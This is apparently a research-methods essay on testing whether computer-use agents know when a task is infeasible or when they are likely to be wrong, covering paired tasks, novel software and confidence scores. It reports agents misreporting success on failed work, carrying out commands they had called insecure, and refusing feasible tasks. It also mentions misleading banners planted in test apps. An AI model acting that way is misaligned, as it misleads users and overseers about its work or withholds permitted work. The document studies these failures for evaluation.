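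GPT-4o got 0 points in 59.3% of cases, and its average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.243. This implies that it reported the problem in only about 8% of cases (2 × 0.243 − 0.407) and hesitated or explored in about a third. Its false-continue rate is 59%, or 92% if exploring counts as carrying on. The 92% figure seems fair here because the agent had already seen enough to stop, though in a live run it should be allowed a few steps to look around. All these rates are rough, because the judge agreed with people on only 76% of 160 cases sampled from the whole benchmark.

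The third set, OSWorld-G, does use screenshots. It comes from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) and has 564 items in which a model must find a point on the screen. In 54 of them the right answer is to refuse, for example when the instruction is to open Firefox but no Firefox icon is visible. Of the existing models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused with any regularity. The team's own model rarely did, even though its training data included over 2.6 million instructions paired with the wrong screenshot. Each item tests a single step, so a model can be right to refuse the click even if the whole task is possible. Firefox might still be installed and reachable through a menu.

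### Why every infeasible task needs a feasible twin

An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on the infeasible ones. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several Windows programs, the UIPath agent similarly scored high on infeasible tasks because it often judged tasks to be incomplete, but it did poorly on feasible ones.

Evaluators can catch this by pairing each infeasible task with a feasible one that differs as little as possible. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) did this with Android screenshots in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* They kept each screenshot and rewrote the instruction to contradict either itself or the screen, for example by asking for a red button when all the buttons were blue. GPT-5 took the right action on 76.2% of the feasible items, but it stopped on only 4.4% of the self-contradictory instructions and 1.1% of those that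 contradicted the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped more often, on 31.5% and 11.5% respectively.

When the prompt told GPT-5 to check feasibility first, it stopped on 50.6% of one kind of conflict and 48.4% of the other, and did as well as before on the feasible items. It could evidently recognize many of the conflicts but did not look for them unless asked. An evaluator should therefore run the test both with and without such a prompt, to measure both whether an agent can recognize conflicts and whether it looks for them unasked.

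With twins, the evaluator can report a second error rate alongside the first:

false-continue rate = infeasible tasks on which the agent carries on / all infeasible tasks

false-refusal rate = feasible tasks that the agent refuses / all feasible tasks

Suppose an evaluator makes 50 pairs of tasks in the warehouse program. The clerk's request is the same in both tasks of a pair, but only one copy of the program has the necessary command. The table shows four imaginary agents.

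| Agent | Carries on (of 50 infeasible) | Refuses (of 50 feasible) | False-continue rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| Never refuses | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses half the tasks at random | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Searches the menus first | 15 | 5 | 30% | 10% |

The two rates add up to 100% for any agent whose refusals don't depend on whether the task is feasible. They add up to 40% for the agent that searches the menus, so it can tell many of the twins apart. But fifty pairs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's false-continue rate is about 19% to 44%.

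Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common infeasible requests are. If the clerk makes 1,000 requests and 20 are infeasible, the agent will carry on with six of those and refuse the other 14. It will also refuse 98 of the 980 feasible requests, so 98 of its 112 refusals will be wrong, and the clerk may well start to ignore them.

*MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model refuses both infeasible and feasible items on OSWorld-G, although the benchmark's 510 feasible items are not matched to the infeasible ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9% of the infeasible items when asked only where to click. When asked separately whether the screen had a place to carry out the instruction, it refused 68.5% to 78.0% of the infeasible items and 3.3% to 9.9% of the feasible ones, depending on the prompt and the image size. The version that caught 78.0% of the infeasible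 items wrongly refused 5.3% of the feasible ones. *MEGA-GUI* uses the version with the lowest false-refusal rate, 3.3%, which caught 68.5% of the infeasible items, because needless refusals frustrate users.

An evaluator should also record how many of the feasible tasks the agent completes. An agent can fail a feasible task by attempting it without success, which is an error of skill, or by refusing it, which is a misjudgment of the task. Cheng and colleagues combine feasible and infeasible tasks in a single score, but their score doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

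### Recognizing a block and acting on it

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (*Agentic Self-Awareness*, 2026) paired feasible tasks with blocked versions and also scored what the agent did after it noticed the block. The agent types commands in a terminal in one set of tasks and serves a shop's simulated customers in the other, so neither set tests screen use. The team blocked tasks by removing something needed to complete them, making the requirements unclear or conflicting, or hiding a problem that appeared only after the agent had started. In one blocked task, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

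To pass a blocked task, an agent had to identify the block, avoid faking a result, formally give up the task and give the right reason. The agent itself, not its harness, had to decide to give up. In a first test on 64 blocked terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the block in 54 but passed only 26. It may not have carried on with every task it failed, since giving up for the wrong reason also counted as a failure.

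Similar cases occur on the desktop. In BLIND-ACT, o4-mini wrote that giving every user access to the files was insecure, suggested a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that 20,000 GB would not fit on the disk and went ahead because the user had asked for it.

Chen and colleagues then searched for better harnesses without changing the model. When they selected only for passing blocked tasks, the pass rate on the terminal tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In the shop, a harness selected the same way passed 8 of 32 new blocked tasks, the same as the original, and solved only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. A harness selected for both blocked and feasible tasks solved 19 feasible tasks and refused none. The shop results come from one run per task, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 19 to 9 is hard to attribute to chance.

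The agent did worst on tasks whose problem appeared only after it had started. With the harnesses selected for both goals, and without requiring the right reason, it passed 44% of these tasks in the terminal (there were only nine) and 24% in the shop. It passed at least 65% of the tasks whose problem was visible from the start. On 11 new shop tasks with hidden problems, it passed none with any harness. A test with only problems visible on the first screen would therefore probably make an agent look better than it is. Evaluators who include later problems should count the agent as carrying on only from the point when the problem becomes visible.

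## Choosing familiar and novel software

A test of self-knowledge needs both software the model knows well and software it doesn't, to show whether the agent is less confident where it knows less. Software is familiar if the model probably met it often in training, and novel if the model probably met it rarely or never. This classification is uncertain because developers rarely publish their training data. The *NorthCUA Technical Report*, for example, describes over 100,000 recorded runs from "dozens of applications" but lists only a representative selection of them. Searching for overlap doesn't remove the uncertainty. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, states that its screening cannot rule out that a model memorized the originals.

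An evaluator therefore has to infer that software is novel or make it novel. Calling a program novel because agents fail in it would partly decide the result in advance. An agent with the same confidence everywhere would look overconfident on "novel" software because the evaluator had picked the programs where it failed.

A program can be novel to one model and familiar to another, or novel in only one respect. The warehouse program has unfamiliar icons, but its functions, such as listing orders, are familiar.

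### New programs and rare ones

Recent releases are the most obvious choice for novel software, since a model cannot have seen a program that did not exist when its training data ended. They may still be partly familiar, because developers often continue training a model after the main cutoff and new programs reuse most of their menus and icons from old ones. The test set also goes out of date, since the next model may have seen everything in it.

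Rare professional programs stay rare for longer, and people depend on them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists test sets for engineering design, health administration and simulated scientific instruments, among others. But professional programs are often hard for reasons other than novelty.

In *TutorialGUI*, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much each reason contributes. They ran GPT-5.5 on 169 tasks in six scientific programs, and it succeeded 19.9% of the time on average. When they gave it instructions drawn from official tutorials and tested in the programs beforehand, its average rose to 48.2%. In the calculator KAlgebra, success rose from 12.9% to 80.7%, so most of the failures there probably came from not knowing the program. In the theorem prover Lean, it rose only from 3.9% to 7.7%, presumably because proving theorems is hard in any program.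 Low confidence in Lean could reflect the difficulty of the mathematics, so KAlgebra is the better test of whether an agent notices that it doesn't know a program.

### Old and new releases of one program

Comparing releases of the same program keeps its purpose and most of its vocabulary constant. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) introduces Deskif-Bench for this kind of comparison, with 255 tasks in six desktop programs: Writer (documents), Impress (slides), Inkscape (drawings), Blender (3D scenes), QGIS (maps) and FreeCAD (engineering design). Each program comes in four releases, spaced roughly evenly in time. Blender's releases, for example, run from version 2.79 to 4.2.

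Each task describes the file the agent should produce but not how to produce it. One QGIS task, for instance, is to make a map that shades countries by GDP in bands of equal width. A script then checks the saved file, using the same thresholds for every release. The team confirmed that every result could be achieved in all four releases and that each script accepted a correct file and rejected altered ones. They left out tasks about the interface itself, such as setting the zoom to 150%, because those don't compare well across releases. They took 102 tasks from OSWorld and another benchmark, and an AI agent wrote the other 153.

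Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each task three times in each release, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. In all six programs, both models solved a larger share of tasks in the newest release than in the oldest. In QGIS, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 65%. In Impress, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 40% to 58% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 52%.

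Wu and colleagues attribute the gains in newer releases to better interfaces. QGIS's toolbox, for example, grew from 272 operations to 440, with fuller descriptions. In the oldest release, an agent tried to build the GDP map from many small steps and failed after 33 turns. In the newest, which has a single operation for bands of equal width, the same agent succeeded in 11. If novelty were the main influence, one might expect agents to do better on the older releases, since people have had longer to write about them. The age of a release is therefore a poor measure of novelty on its own. If an agent were more confident in the newer QGIS, an evaluator could not tell whether it knew that release better or found it easier to use.

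The agents also worked through each program's programming interface rather than its screen, so the results don't show how agents cope with moved buttons. They do bear on self-knowledge, because in 581 runs the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the check. In 416 of these, the agent had read the saved result back and still reported success.

An evaluator could use the same design with screenshots. *SKILL.nb* (2026) did something similar by upgrading GitLab, a website for managing code, from version 15.7 to 16.11 with the official procedure. The upgrade kept the task data and replaced the navigation.

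New software releases are most useful for testing outdated knowledge. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% of 176 tasks kept the same steps. In the others, the update had added or removed steps, moved the starting point, renamed controls or introduced distractions. Three models that received correct steps for the old version did noticeably worse on the new one. *REBASE* (2026), which tested recorded steps on new versions of nine apps, describes such failures as silent. An agent that remembers a procedure that used to work has good reason to be confident, so for each program, a test should include some tasks whose steps changed and some whose steps did not.

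### Familiar programs with altered controls

Evaluators can also change a familiar program, which gives them the most control over what differs. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content an evaluator can set in a text file. They tested seven agents on fifteen short tasks in more than 10,000 runs, applying eight variations in color, font, language and text. Across versions of the apps, the average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%.

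Novelty doesn't explain all of this difference. Some versions contain text meant to mislead the agent, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Kimi-VL did especially badly with such text, and it also did badly with the apps in German. Comparing the best version with the worst also exaggerates the effect, because chance alone would separate them somewhat, though hardly by 59 points.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *GUI-Perturbed* restyled web pages and shuffled their buttons, then gave three models the same 390 items as before. Overall accuracy barely changed, but 14.9% of the answers flipped, 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Shrinking the page to 70% flipped 15.5%, 485 from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. Such pairs suit a test of self-knowledge because the agent's confidence should fall on the items it now gets wrong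 and rise on those it now gets right. The evaluator should also run the unaltered pages twice, since some answers may flip by chance.

*RealGUINoise* (2026) pairs clean tasks with noisy ones, covering 42 kinds of disturbance. The noise substantially changed the steps agents took even when they completed the task, so an evaluator who looked only at the final result would miss the effect.

The weakness of altered programs is that they stay mostly familiar. Alterations can also be unfair. For example, if an evaluator makes a trash-can icon save the file, a confident wrong click shows only that the agent knows what trash cans usually mean. Replacing the icon with one that has no established meaning is fairer because it gives the agent a reason to be unsure.

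### Programs written for the test

A finished model cannot have been trained on a program that the evaluator has just written and not yet published. Such programs used to be expensive to produce, but AI agents can now write them. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to design and write 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, such as mail, slides and video. In a sample of 20, each took about four hours and cost an estimated $71. The team then chose one program per category, wrote ten tasks for each and checked them by hand. The table compares success on these tasks with success on 244 OSWorld tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

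| Agent | OSWorld | New programs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% | −8.3 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 79.5% | 60.0% | −19.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.6% | 38.3% | −29.3 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 67.6% | 35.0% | −32.6 |

The differences can't be attributed to novelty alone, because the new tasks may be harder or easier than OSWorld's. The gap between GPT-5.4 and EvoCUA-32B is more informative, growing from 6 points on OSWorld to 39 on the new programs. EvoCUA-32B may depend more on knowing OSWorld's programs, or harder tasks may lower weaker agents' scores more. GPT-5.4 may also have an advantage because a model from the same family wrote the new programs.

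The team isolated familiarity better in another experiment by training the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on runs from either OSWorld's programs or the generated ones. The version trained on OSWorld's programs scored 61.5% on OSWorld and 33.3% on the generated programs, while the other scored 57.0% and 40.0%. Each version beat the other on the kind of software it had trained on, by 4.5 and 6.7 points, although 6.7 points is only eight tasks. An evaluator who can train an open model could create familiarity in the same way and check whether the model's confidence changes with it.

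Generated programs also have problems. After up to two rounds of repairs, they still failed 8.5% of the functional tests on average, and an agent is right to be unsure about a broken button. Jin and colleagues have also released their programs, so later models may train on them.

Even a new program can become familiar if every run starts from the same state. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's successful runs and replayed the same clicks and keystrokes with a script that did not read the screen. On OSWorld, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the agent in 70.6%. The team then built DigiWorld, a set of 15 Android apps with varying data, appearance and starting screens. The agent succeeded in 45.7% of DigiWorld tasks and the script in 6.9%. An agent that has memorized the steps could be confident and right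 without understanding the software, so evaluators should vary the data and the starting screen in both familiar and novel software.

D'Oro and colleagues also object to counting only the best of several attempts, since a failed attempt can change the user's files. Counting only the best attempt is an even bigger problem for tests of confidence, because each attempt has its own confidence score and outcome.

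### What else changes with novelty

Novel software often differs from familiar software in other ways that affect both accuracy and confidence. The 70% zoom in *GUI-Perturbed*, for example, lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points on pages that were otherwise the same. These differences are a particular problem for comparisons of confidence on consumer and professional software, which tend to differ in every row of the table.

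| What changes | Why it matters | How to match or record it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen resolution | Fine detail may disappear when the harness shrinks the screenshot | Use one resolution and one scaling for all programs, and record the image size the model receives |
| Size of targets | Small buttons are harder to hit, even for an agent that knows them | Record each target's width and height in pixels, and compare targets of similar size |
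| Length of task | Every extra step is another chance to fail | Have a person do each task, count the steps, and compare tasks of similar length |
| Specialist vocabulary | The agent may not know the subject, whatever the program | Ask about the term separately, and add a version of the instruction in plain words |

A fixed resolution favors some programs over others. Ullrich and colleagues found that a higher resolution usually helped UI-TARS, an agent that works from screenshots alone, but lowered its success when the apps had a dark theme. Part of the test is therefore worth repeating at a second resolution.

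Single clicks are easier to match than whole tasks. An evaluator could compare the warehouse program with a mail program by showing both at the same resolution, choosing toolbar icons of the same size, and asking for one click each time. If no match exists, the evaluator can group the items by target size or task length and compare familiar and novel software within each group.

### Checking that software is novel to the model

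The evaluator should check which programs each model knows before the main test, and fix the familiar and novel groups before looking at any success rates. One check is to show a screenshot with the title and logo covered and ask for the program's name. Another is to name the program without showing it and ask what its menus contain. Any model can guess "File", "Edit" and "Help", so only the unusual entries should count. Asking the same question about a program written for the test shows how many entries a model gets right by guessing.

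The evaluator can also ask what particular controls do, as GUI Knowledge Bench does for 292 applications. With a screenshot, a model may read the label or infer the function from the layout. Asking again without the screenshot better shows what it already knew. The answers depend on the model's training as well as its capability. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained to operate software scored 75.5% on GUI Knowledge Bench, above o3's 73.3%, and did especially well on the functions of controls. A program that is novel to a general model may be familiar to a smaller, specialized one.

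A model that correctly describes a program's unusual menus has almost certainly encountered the program before. Failing to describe them is weaker evidence that the program is new to the model, because a model may recognize a screen it can't recall. In doubtful cases, it can help to check whether documentation improves the model's performance. When Wu and colleagues supplied official manuals for eight widely used programs, four models' success rates changed by between −1.9 and +1.4 points. In the scientific programs, material that Fu and colleagues prepared from tutorials raised three models' averages by 15 to 28 points, which suggests that the models had lacked the knowledge. But letting GPT-5.5 consult the original tutorials raised its average by only 4.6 points, so a small gain doesn't show that a program is familiar.

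### How many programs to test

An evaluator usually wants to know how an agent behaves in unfamiliar software generally. Three programs are a very small sample of such software, no matter how many clicks the agent makes in them. Clicks in the same program involve the same icons and conventions, so an agent that gets one click wrong is more likely to get others wrong.

In Wu and colleagues' results for the newest releases of their eight programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate ranged from 54.3% in Blender to 96.8% in FreeCAD, with an average of about 70%. Some of that spread is chance, because each program had only 31 to 76 tasks. Without that chance variation, the standard deviation between programs is about 12 points, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.074 between two results from the same program.

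That seems small, but its effect grows with the number of items per program. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey statistics for the design effect, the factor by which such a correlation inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (items per program − 1)

With 500 items from three programs, there are about 167 per program and the design effect is about 13. The 500 items are therefore as informative as about 38 independent items (500 divided by 13). The table shows the effect of drawing 500 items from more programs. The margins are for an average success rate of 70%.

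| Programs | Items per program | Equivalent independent items | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 167 | 38 | ±32 |
| 10 | 50 | 108 | ±10 |
| 25 | 20 | 208 | ±7 |
| 50 | 10 | 300 | ±5 |
| 100 | 5 | 386 | ±5 |

Treating all 500 items as independent would wrongly give a margin of ±4 points. With three programs, the correct margin is ±32 points, so the true average could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. The margin is this wide partly because the evaluator must estimate the spread between programs from only three averages. These figures use success rates from a single study, and AUROC or overconfidence may vary more or less between programs, so a pilot with about ten programs should come first.

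For real results, evaluators can calculate the effect of grouping directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts with the ordinary standard error (SE) and adds the products of deviations for items from the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of items, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j from the same group, in this case the same program. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

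The correction is unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that corrected intervals can still fail on small grouped test sets. An alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the average varies. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, intervals built by resampling only the repeated attempts contained the true value 17% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Resampling the tasks and app settings as well brought this to 95%. However, the team kept the 15 apps fixed, so their intervals apply only to those apps. To generalize to other software, an evaluator has to resample whole programs too.

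A reasonable plan is 50 familiar and 50 novel programs with ten items each. Programs from one suite, such as Writer and Impress, share many menus and should count as one. Generated programs need the same caution because they look much alike unless someone specifies different designs. In SoftwareGym, explicit design instructions raised a measure of structural diversity from 4.9 to 83.6.

Fifty generated programs would cost about $3,500, at $71 each. It is better to mix them with rare professional programs and recent releases, and to report results for each kind separately. If an agent is overconfident when using the professional programs but not the generated ones, small targets or specialist vocabulary may be the reason. If it is overconfident with all three kinds, novelty is more likely the reason.

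## Obtaining a confidence score from the agent

After choosing the programs, an evaluator needs a confidence score for every action the agent proposes in them. The simplest way is to ask the agent for one. The evaluator can also compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, from repeated attempts at the same click, or from the model's internal state. These methods require different kinds of access to the model and support different conclusions about what the agent knows.

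### Five sources of confidence

An evaluator can get a confidence score from any model, even one that returns only text, by asking a question such as "From 1 to 10, how sure are you that this click is right?" *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a language model retrieves this score from information it has already stored internally, and that this information is more than a copy of the probabilities the model gave to its words. The stated score is therefore worth collecting even when those probabilities are available.

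In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its click and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability the model gives to "A", even if it answers "B". Some developers do not reveal these probabilities. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) could get them from only two of the six proprietary models they tested.

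A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can also use those of the tokens that specify the click.

Another option is to have the model answer the same request several times, with some randomness, and see whether it clicks in the same place. *SafeGround* (2026) measures how widely the clicks spread over the screen. Temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, affects the spread, so the evaluator should keep it fixed and report it.

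Finally, an evaluator can train a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the screenshot and instruction. The classifier learns from past actions labeled right or wrong and predicts whether a new one is right. It is often a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations.

| Source | Access needed | Extra work per action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text output | A short answer |
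| P(True) | Token probabilities | A second call to the model |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Repeated samples | Text output | Ten calls for ten samples |
| Classifier on activations | The model's weights and labeled actions | Almost none after training |

Which source ranks errors best is a separate question, and the answer varies between agents.

### Doubt about where to click

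Many agents write a click as two three-digit numbers, one digit at a time. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible digits at one position:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of digit v. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one digit and ln 10 (about 2.30) if it spreads the probability evenly over all ten.

Suppose the warehouse program has two similar icons, one centered at x = 512 and the other at x = 612, on a grid from 0 to 999. The model is equally likely to choose either, so it gives 50% each to 5 and 6 as the first digit. The entropy of that digit is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69. Once the model has written 5, it gives 100% to 1 and then to 2 as the remaining digits, so their entropies are 0. In another case, the model would always choose the same icon and gives 100% to each of the first two digits, but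 gives 10% to each of the ten possible final digits.

| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure which icon to click | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Unsure where on the icon to click | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.77 |

The second click is safe if the icon covers everything from 510 to 519, but its average entropy is higher. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports a real pair like this from the statistics program Stata, where average entropy was 1.41 for a correct click and 0.92 for a wrong one. The paper therefore gives more weight to the leading digits. P(True) was 0.98 for both Stata clicks.

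Averaging over the whole response hides even more of the model's uncertainty. Suppose the response has 40 tokens, most of which describe the target or format the command. The model gives 50% to the doubtful digit it writes and 99% to each of the other 39 tokens. Its average confidence is (39 × 0.99 + 0.50) / 40, or about 98%, even though it was equally likely to click the other icon.

Li and colleagues found that real agents' averages behave this way. On ScreenSpot-v2, MAI-UI-8B gave its tokens an average probability of 95.2% and got 94.5% of its clicks right. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the average was almost the same (93.9%), but only 49.4% of the clicks were right. The average describes how predictable the text was rather than how likely the click was to be correct, so this isn't overconfidence in quite the same sense as a stated confidence of 94% would be. But anyone who used the average as a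 confidence score would trust the agent far too much in professional software.

Weighting digit entropy by position requires a model that writes each digit as a separate token on a fixed scale, which some models don't do. Digit entropy can also miss doubt that arises earlier in the response. If an agent first writes "I will click the arrow icon to archive the order", it then generates the coordinates based on that decision. Low entropy in the digits shows that the agent is sure where the arrow is, but it may still have doubted what the arrow does. To capture that doubt, an evaluator can ask about the icon's function or resample the whole response, including the reasoning.

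### Reporting ignorance, holding information and being predictable

A confidence score that predicts errors can support three different claims. The first is that the agent reports its ignorance, for example by stating a lower number when it is likely to be wrong. The second is that the agent has information about its ignorance, whether or not it reports that information. The third, which requires no self-knowledge, is only that an outsider can predict the agent's errors, for example by guessing that it will often miss a tiny unlabeled icon.

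A predictor outside the agent can score well overall even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts but only 0.5, which is chance level, within either task. On a set of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

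Of the five sources, only stated numbers can directly show that an agent reports its ignorance. Token probabilities and repeated samples can show that it has information about its ignorance, whether or not it reports it. The same is true of P(True) unless the model's written answer also changes, since a model that writes "A" when the probability of "A" is 98% and when it is 60% doesn't report the difference.

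A classifier trained to predict the agent's errors from its activations can show at most that the agent holds information about those errors, because the evaluator, not the agent, extracts it. The activations also encode the screenshot and instruction, so the classifier may only have learned which screens are hard. To check for this, the evaluator should train a second classifier on the same labels using only the screenshot and instruction, and test both on programs absent from training. If the two do equally well, the result shows only that the agent's errors are predictable.

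*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for models that choose an agent's next step, testing whether a classifier could tell if the previous step had worked. On phone screens described in text, classifiers trained on three models' activations reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 on apps they had not seen. A classifier that read only the input text scored 0.59, and the models' own outputs scored 0.63 to 0.69. In simulated household and shopping tasks, the activation classifiers scored 1.00, but this is not evidence of hidden knowledge, because failed steps left obvious traces such as "Nothing happens" and the text classifier also scored 1.00.

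The phone result is better evidence, although a stronger reader of the same text might have scored well above 0.59. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger outsider. It compared predictions of whether a language model would answer a question correctly, based on either the model's own activations or those of another model given the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so one model's activations carried a lot of information about another's errors.

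When the team tested the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The team still trained the classifiers on all the questions. Training only on disagreements would have let them succeed by predicting the opposite of the other model's result. An evaluator of computer-use agents could run the same test with a second vision model, using clicks that only one of the two models gets right. Knowing what an icon does may be more like recalling a fact than doing mathematics, but that remains to be tested.

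In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted the success of agents working in Bash, SQL and Python from their activations, and did better than with scores based on the generated text. A classifier could also beat those scores by recognizing hard tasks, so beating them isn't enough to show that an agent knows what it does not know.

Kim and Moon found signs that models contain information that is missing from their self-reports. They asked vision models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual tasks, such as counting objects or reading charts. Given two kinds of task, the predictions of 26 open models identified the harder one only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and scored 87%, but the task it predicted would be its worst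 was one of its best.

They then removed the part of each model's accuracy that the other models' accuracy could explain. The remainder had a correlation of 0.12 with the open models' stated predictions and 0.26 with the probabilities these models gave to their own answers on five questions of each kind. Confidence stated right after each answer had a correlation of 0.13. These correlations are modest, the 0.12 is not clearly different from zero, and they concern kinds of questions rather than single clicks. Still, they suggest that an evaluator who collects only stated numbers may underestimate how much information a model has about its own accuracy.

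### When to ask

An evaluator can ask for the agent's confidence before it chooses a click, after it proposes one but before the harness carries it out, or after the next screenshot arrives. Asking between the proposal and the click is the most useful for preventing mistakes, because the agent has a particular click to judge and can still stop. Asking after the click tests whether the agent can check a result. This may not help in the warehouse example, because the order disappears from the list whether the click was right or wrong.

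It is hard to be sure that an agent estimates its confidence before it starts working on a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a task before predicting whether it would succeed. A computer-use agent that reasons before answering could similarly look for an icon before estimating whether it can find it.

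*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence estimates made before, during and after a run, though for coding agents rather than computer-use agents. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change about 107 lines of code on average. Success meant passing the task's tests. A separate agent built on the same model gave the estimates, and it could read files but not run code or change anything. Before the run it saw the task and the existing code, during the run it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed repair. In a last condition, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

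| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

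After the run, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success for an agent that succeeded 22% of the time. All three models were overconfident before and after the run. Seeing the finished repair didn't help them tell good repairs from bad ones. Their AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.64 before the run and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Each model's AUROC was slightly higher before the run, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the agent.

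Confidence fell during the runs, by about as much in those that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop is not good evidence that the agents were noticing trouble. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. An evaluator who asked only once, between a quarter and halfway through, could have found GPT-5.2-Codex overconfident by 30 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 20. Three quarters of the way through, Claude would have looked underconfident.

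A separate agent gave the estimates, so the study shows how well a model judges the work of a copy of itself. The agent that did the work might have judged it more accurately because it had tried the alternatives, or less accurately because it had already committed to its approach.

Barkan and colleagues also studied timing. They had ten models work on 499 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after the run than after the first step, although the team had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite the study for the finding that predictions of success do not improve with task familiarity. Familiarity in the study means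 progress within a task, so the result doesn't show whether an agent judges itself better in a program it encountered often in training.

Another of their experiments tested whether models learn from experience. Each model received nine offers of coding work in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. It could see the results of its earlier attempts. The team chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, but all the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more offers and earned more.

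Asking an agent for its confidence halfway through a long run may be too early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that uncertainty measured partway through long research tasks has limited use in predicting failure, and notes that agents often abandon one line of search for another.

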